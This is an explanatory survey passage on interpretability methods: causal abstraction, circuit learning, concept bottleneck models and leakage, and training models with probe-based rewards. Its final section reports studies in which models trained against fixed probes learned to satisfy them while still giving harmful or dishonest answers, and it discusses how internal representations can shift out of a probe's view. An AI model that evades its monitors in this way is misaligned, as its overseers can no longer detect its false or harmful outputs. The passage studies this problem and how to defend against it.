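| Six layers, ordinary distillation | 15.7 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Six layers, with interventions | 13.5 | 77.1 | 81.4 |

The gains are consistent but modest. An earlier six-layer student that trained on 33 times as much text scored higher on GLUE, with 79.6. Swaps also give the student more targets to learn from, so part of the gain may have little to do with matching mechanisms. Deliberately pairing the wrong layers would show how large that part is. The student is no more readable than its teacher, because its layers have no named variables.

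### Learning the graph

In all these experiments, a person guessed the causal model. The alternative is to learn which parts of a network influence which others. Researchers call the resulting graph a circuit if it is a small part of the network that is enough to produce some behaviour. The usual methods estimate how much intervening on each connection would change the output.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace the interventions with regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the network once on a set of inputs and records the activity of every component. It then predicts each component from those in earlier layers by minimising

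‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

X holds the recorded activity, and A holds a weight for every possible connection. The weights that survive the penalty become the lines of the graph, as in Bach and colleagues' search for dependent labelling rules. Here the order of the layers fixes the direction of each line, so the program doesn't have to search for a graph without loops.

Yin and colleagues compared it with two intervention-based methods on 17 test networks with known circuits. An error is a missing, extra or reversed arrow.

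| Method | Average errors per network | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 34 seconds |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16 seconds |
| CircuitLasso with non-linear functions | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |

The linear version is therefore about as accurate as the better of the two older methods and three times as fast. About four-fifths of its errors were missing arrows.

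Speed matters more when the components are the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each number ideally stands for a single concept. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues traced a feature for words ending in "-self" back from layer 12 to layer 8. But their graph also linked "-self" to hunger and thirst, which they attribute to words that often occur in the same sentences. Regression on recorded activity finds features that vary together, and they warn against reading its weights as exact causal effects.

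They also used the features to correct a biased classifier, trained to predict professions from biographies in which profession and gender always went together. CircuitLasso ranked the features by their weight in the prediction, a person picked out those that tracked gender, and the researchers set these to zero and retrained the classifier. With features from the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, accuracy on balanced data rose from 70.8% to 96.9%. An intervention-based method reached 96.0% but took 1,056 seconds, compared with 125 for CircuitLasso. The correction used features from only one layer, so it supports the ranking of features but not the graph between layers.

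In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) try to learn a general method for finding circuits. They represent each transformer as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and possible paths for information as edges. They train a graph network, the kind of model Cranmer and colleagues used for particles, on 25 cases with known circuits, then use it to score the edges in new cases. Related edges exchange messages because the effect of intervening on one path can depend on another path into the same component.

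On 16 new cases, the median score was 0.946, where the score is roughly the chance that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. Without messages between edges, the median was 0.926, so the graph helped a little. A different method, fitted separately to each network, reached 0.950. The graph network's advantage is that it doesn't need new training for each case.

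Most of these known circuits exist because of interchange intervention training. To make a test case, researchers compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, then use a strict form of this training to produce a more natural-looking transformer with the same circuit. Tan, Maynard and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct reference circuit for ordinarily trained transformers.

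### The uniqueness objection

There may be no unique circuit or causal model to find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a theorem to this effect. Their argument has these premises:

1. A causal model explains a network if some mapping makes every interchange intervention succeed.
2. The mapping may be any reversible function of each layer's vector, however complicated.
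3. There are at most countably many inputs, as with text, and different inputs always produce different vectors in every layer.
4. In every layer, each possible answer has some vector that leads to it.
5. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own place.
6. The network solves the task.

It follows that every algorithm for the task explains the network. Passing the test then gives no information about which algorithm the network uses.

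The addition example shows why. By premise 3, the vector for (1, 2, 3) identifies that input, so a complicated enough mapping can look up the input and label its vector "S = 3". After someone changes the label to "S = 9", the mapping only has to return a vector that makes the network output 12, and such a vector exists by premise 4. The mapping has done the addition, and it could do the work of any other algorithm just as well.

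Sutter and colleagues prove that premise 3 almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Premise 4 can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice. Premise 2 is therefore the natural one to reject.

The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. Language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a non-linear mapping, interchange accuracy was perfect even for models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful mapping reached nearly 100% interchange accuracy at every stage of training.

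Méloux and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without such powerful mappings. In the exclusive-or network described in the first section, they assigned ranges of neuron values directly to 0 and 1 and still found many explanations. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of ways to map an algorithm onto the network from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

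Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. The researchers also ask whether it is reasonable to reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

### Narrowing the choice

Researchers can restrict the mapping to rotations, as distributed alignment search does. A rotation can't look up inputs, so the proof no longer applies. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, the accuracy of linear mappings rose and fell roughly with the model's own ability, as one would hope, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument for the restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an empirical argument, that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks do have such encodings, and a search limited to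 rotations would miss any that exist in larger models.

Another option is to require the mapping to work on new inputs, which exposes mappings that have memorised their examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear mappings on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. Wu and colleagues had seen the same with a randomly initialised model of Alpaca's size. Their search reached up to 69% accuracy on this model, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but 0% on all the transfer tests that Alpaca had passed.

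Neither remedy is complete. For example, suppose a layer holds a, b and c as three separate numbers, and the network outputs their sum. One direction in that layer corresponds to S = a + b and another to T = b + c. Replacing the value of S in (1, 2, 3) with its value from (4, 5, 6) gives 9 + 3 = 12, and doing the same with T gives 1 + 11 = 12. Each result matches the causal model that computes that sum first. Both models pass with linear mappings on every possible input, although they add the numbers in a different order.

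Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, change the question. They ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without saying what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test works like this:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
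2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal vectors into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variants than to the other network. If it is closer about half the time, the networks count as equivalent and score 1. If it is always closer, they score 0.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one duplicate-finding algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

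Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one.

This makes the lack of a unique description less of a problem, but some of the earlier difficulties remain. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts of the language models don't matter, and they took this from the published circuits. Their similarity measure is linear, so it also depends on an assumption about how networks encode information.

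### Does training remove the ambiguity?

Training on a causal model removes the freedom to pick a convenient mapping afterwards from an enormous set, because the researcher fixes the mapping before training starts. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues therefore does not apply to the result. If the loss reaches zero, S is where the researcher wanted it. The loss rarely reaches zero in practice, and the best digit network still failed about 3% of the interchange tests on new combinations.

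The guarantee that S is a correct description of the network does not make it the only correct one. Even if training succeeds perfectly, so that one layer of the adding network holds S and c, the layer before it may still hold a, b and c separately, in which case the model with T = b + c also passes every test at that earlier layer.

There is still a good reason to prefer S in this network. T can be split into b and c in the earlier layer, just as the entailment variable could be split into two words. But a and b are no longer available separately in the later layer, so the network must already have added them.

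## Concepts taken from a trained model and used to train again

Interchange intervention training and concept bottleneck models both require someone to decide first which variables the network should have. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer holds a value for each concept on a list, such as "yellow legs" or "bone spur", and the model computes its answer from those values alone. Newer methods take the list from a trained network instead of a person. Some researchers also use readings of a network's internal features to train the same network again.

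### Changing one concept to change the answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x), and ŷ = f(ĉ).

In a concept bottleneck model, the encoder g turns an image x into concept values ĉ, and the classifier f turns those values into an answer ŷ. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trains such models to identify birds and to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray model uses ten medical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Training can penalise errors in the concepts as well as in the answers. The penalty on concept errors is another case of the term μ · D, where D measures disagreement with people's labels for the concepts.

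The classifier is often linear, which makes its predictions easy to trace. Each concept adds its value times its weight to a class's score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a model that wrongly classified an image of a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set that concept's value to zero, the model gave the correct answer. A dermatologist who sees no such nests in the image could make the same correction without knowing anything about the encoder. Koh and colleagues found that correcting mistaken concepts in this way improved accuracy significantly.

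### Lists made in advance

Hand-made concept lists take a lot of work, because someone has to label every concept in thousands of images. The labels can also be poor. In the standard collection of bird photographs, a single non-expert labelled each attribute, and the choice between "red belly" and "rufous belly" is partly subjective.

A language model can write the list instead, but it does so without seeing the images. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch", which a camera can't record, and "medical report", which appears in none of the images. Even a visible concept may not help tell the classes apart. A list from experts leaves out whatever they haven't noticed, which can matter when a network is better than they are. For example, other researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

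### Taking the concepts from the network

De Santis and colleagues, who worked at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, therefore start from an ordinary image classifier that has already learned the task. Their method, M-CBM, has four steps:

1. **Find features.** A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Yin and colleagues used on language models, turns the network's internal vector a into a sparse list h and then reconstructs a from h. Its loss is ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where â is the reconstruction. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things, 2,048 numbers become 8,192, of which about 39 are active for an average image.
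2. **Name them.** GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It then describes what the first ten have in common. It may not use the name of a class.
3. **Label images.** GPT-4.1 marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. **Train the bottleneck.** A new layer learns to predict these labels from the network's internal vector, and a linear classifier learns to predict the answer from the concepts. The original network stays fixed.

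De Santis and colleagues train a new bottleneck layer on the labels, which pushes each concept to match its name. They decided against using the autoencoder's features directly as the bottleneck, though this would be simpler, because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature does. Here a language model labels the images, without labelling functions.

The table compares accuracies when each prediction depends on about five concepts. LF-CBM and VLG-CBM start from concept lists written by language models. DN-CBM also uses a sparse autoencoder, but applies it to CLIP, a general model of images and text.

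| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 7 | 1,000 |
| Concepts found by M-CBM | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, with every image labelled | 69.1% | 64.6% | too slow to run |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

M-CBM came within three to seven points of the original network and outperformed every method it was compared with. DN-CBM's weak results suggest that it matters which network the features come from. DN-CBM's two most important concepts for one melanoma image were "magnesium" and "ted".

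For each image and class, De Santis and colleagues count the fewest concepts that account for 95% of the total contribution to the score. The average is about five. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the largest contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", 1.75 for a grey body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for black wings. The first three make up 94% of the total and the first four 97%, so the count is four. The bird model uses 271 concepts in total.

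The result depends heavily on the labeller. GPT-4.1's labels matched the human labels for birds only 69% of the time when it was given 25 images at once. Giving it one image at a time raised this to 74%, but would have raised the cost for ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72% to 57%, below LF-CBM's accuracy.

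They present these models as readable approximations of the original networks, but they compare only accuracies, not individual answers, so the models' fidelity to those networks is unknown, as it was for the breast tumour rules of Alsowail and colleagues.

### When a concept holds more than its name

A concept bottleneck leaks if its values carry information about the answer that the concepts don't contain. Suppose two species of bird both have yellow legs, and the encoder gives "yellow legs" a value of 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for the other. The classifier can use this difference to tell the species apart. Its answers are right, but "yellow legs" can't explain them, because both species have yellow legs. Leakage also makes corrections fail. If a person changes both values to 1, which is correct for both birds, the model can no longer tell them apart.

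*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a case of leakage in which the value for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy and often raises it, so it doesn't show up in the usual test scores.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the answer as

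I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The predicted concept Ĉᵢ then reveals more about the answer Y than the true concept Cᵢ does. A concept can also leak information about other concepts.

When true concept labels exist, researchers can measure leakage in several ways:

- **Compare information.** Estimate both sides of the inequality and take the difference.
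- **Insert the true values.** If accuracy falls when the true concepts replace the predicted ones, the classifier was relying on something else.
- **Shuffle the labels.** Retrain the model with concept labels from the wrong images. These labels contain nothing about the image, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information some other way.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the last two tests and finds that LF-CBM leaks strongly, so even its accuracy in the table above comes partly from leakage. A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 on the first measure, and the worst of four designs scored 0.108. The best design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

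### What a limit of five concepts does

Automatically discovered concepts have no true labels, so De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing every bird concept with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". They then had the images labelled as usual and retrained the model.

The original version of VLG-CBM nearly matched the accuracy of the ordinary network using only one or two of these phrases per prediction. This version assigns each concept to certain classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. A concept found only in pictures of shrikes is almost the same as the label "shrike", whatever its name. Labelling every concept on all images removed this shortcut, and accuracy dropped.

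For M-CBM, real concepts gave better accuracy than nonsense ones when each prediction used three to five concepts. With ten or more, the two were about equal, so accuracy in that case is not evidence that the concept names mean anything.

The main reason is that a linear classifier can recover a network's internal vector from enough weighted sums of its numbers. The bird network's vector has 512 numbers, so a bottleneck of 512 different weighted sums is enough, even if the weights are random. De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which about half as many concepts as numbers preserved accuracy, and their own lists of 278 concepts for birds and 2,648 for ImageNet are both long enough for this. A classifier that uses only five values at a time can't recover the vector, so it depends more on each value being informative on its own.

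The limit reduces leakage but doesn't end it, since models with nonsense concepts still did far better than chance. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses another remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the classifier. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.95. But eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code, so rounding doesn't guarantee that the concepts mean what their names suggest. De Santis and colleagues suggest trying several bottleneck layers in a row. They also point out that only the last step of such a model is readable, because the encoder that detects the concepts is still an ordinary network.

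### Internal features as rewards

M-CBM leaves the original network as it was. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability, has used internal features to change a network's behaviour. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking each claim with a stronger model and a web search is too expensive to repeat throughout training. Earlier research had found that a model's internal vectors often indicate that a statement is false even when the model writes it anyway, so they trained probes to read this signal:

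1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. Two probes learned from these labels, one to find claims and one to estimate whether a claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, withdraw or correct it.
3. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, estimate whether a withdrawal or a correction resolves the error. Their scores, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, are the reward.
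4. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

The model in training writes text, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes it, and the reward probes read only the frozen copy.

After 360 training steps, the complete system, using the best of 32 candidate responses at each flagged claim, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting them while the answer was being written, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so about half of the 58% reduction doesn't depend on training with feature rewards.

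The probes detected only 56% of the false claims. Of the claims they detected, the model corrected 22%, withdrew 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

Still, the rewards for the first 300 steps cost only about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not simply learn to say less. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by a point or less, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two points.

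Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final answers, so any consistent mistakes would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this. They also found that when the probes chose among 256 candidate corrections, their choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those Gemma rated highest in its written output.

### The argument for steering what a model learns

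Goodfire sees this experiment as a first step towards controlling what a model learns from each example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model that trains on mathematics written in pirate style. The model gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate. In ordinary training, one can only accept or reject both changes together. With a sparse autoencoder, one can split the update to the model into named parts, such as arithmetic and pirate speech, and in principle keep only the arithmetic.

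The larger argument is that training could use more of the information in feedback. An expert can explain in a paragraph what is wrong with an answer, but most training reduces the paragraph to a single number. If the parts of a model have names, the words of the feedback can be matched to the parts they concern. Named parts would also let developers check during training whether the model is learning something unwanted, rather than having to guess in advance what that might be and test for it afterwards.

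The obvious method, removing the pirate direction from every update, fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate speech if the data keep rewarding it. Goodfire's principle is therefore to give the training process an acceptable alternative rather than oppose it. The company reports that its current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviour, and that complex behaviour will need much better interpretability tools.

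### Similarity learned from people

Researchers can also use human judgements to interpret a model's internals. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that doesn't belong. A vision model represents each image as a vector, so it can do the task by pairing the two closest vectors and picking the remaining image. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) report that most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture.

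Google DeepMind, where both work, had access to millions of such human judgements, but these covered only a few thousand images. Models trained on them directly soon fitted those images too closely and lost other skills. The researchers therefore went through a teacher:

1. They kept a large vision model fixed and trained a small adapter on top of it to match the human choices.
2. This teacher made millions of odd-one-out choices on a million other images.
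3. They trained other vision models, the students, to match the teacher's choices.

The students' vectors became organized by category, although nobody had given the models a hierarchy of categories. For example, the vectors for two dogs moved closer together, while those for an owl and a truck moved further apart. The students' answers matched people's much more often, including on new tasks such as arranging many images by similarity. The students also got better at learning a category from a single image and at handling unfamiliar kinds of images.

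The supervision target here is harder to read than a tree or a list of rules. A person can check any single choice, but the hierarchy is only implicit in millions of choices taken together.

### Can training spoil the reading?

All of these methods that change a network are open to the objection that training may improve a probe's reading without improving the network's behaviour. Suppose a probe computes w · h from an internal vector h, and a high value goes with false statements. Training that penalises high values can lower them either by making the network produce fewer false statements or by making it represent them in a direction that w doesn't measure. In the second case, the network makes just as many false statements, and the probe is no longer useful for detecting them. This is usually possible because many different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour.

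The objection partly reflects a common hope, described in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026), that developers will keep interpretability tools out of training and use them only to audit the finished model, as a teacher keeps exam questions out of lessons. Some people in AI safety call training on these tools "the most forbidden technique". Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replies that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that only experiments can show whether readings of a model's internals are worse stand-ins than its outputs.

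Experiments so far support the simplest form of the objection. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy probes for harmful or dishonest answers. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied them, but harmful answers remained common.

To avoid spoiling the reward probes, Goodfire has them read a frozen copy of the model, so the model being trained can raise its score only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own vectors. In the experiment with Gemma, the probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, so training had not spoiled them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a similar finding, that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable if its score affects training but no gradient passes through the probe. As with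 any imperfect reward, the model could still learn to write text that scores well without being true. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change their result.

Another approach is to keep updating the probe as the model changes. The same study that found fixed probes easy to satisfy also tested updated ones. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, they raised the honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New probes trained from scratch afterwards could still detect dishonesty about as well as before. On harmful requests, however, the models rarely refused outright and often produced garbled text, since a probe indicates what to avoid without showing what a good answer looks like.

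Nanda had expected updating to be the riskier choice, because in the long run it rewards a model for being hard to probe at all. The study found no sign of this, but it does not show what would happen under stronger optimisation.

A probe can also become less accurate when training does not target it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained a model on a coding reward unrelated to the probe. The fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. A drop in a probe's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned to evade it.

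*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection but offers the human brain as a counterexample. People feel compassion when they only believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward seems to respond to a belief, which is an internal state. The post calls this approach "not-obviously-doomed" but warns that human compassion often fails in practice.

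Critics in the discussion of Nanda's essay worry more that companies will use any useful technique until somebody shows that it damages auditing tools. They think companies should have to show beforehand that it doesn't.

Goodfire and Nanda suggest that damage to one tool may leave others intact. Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and keeping slower, more powerful ones for the final audit. The audit's independence would depend on how much the tools differ. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how networks represent information, and a change that defeats one of them might defeat the rest.
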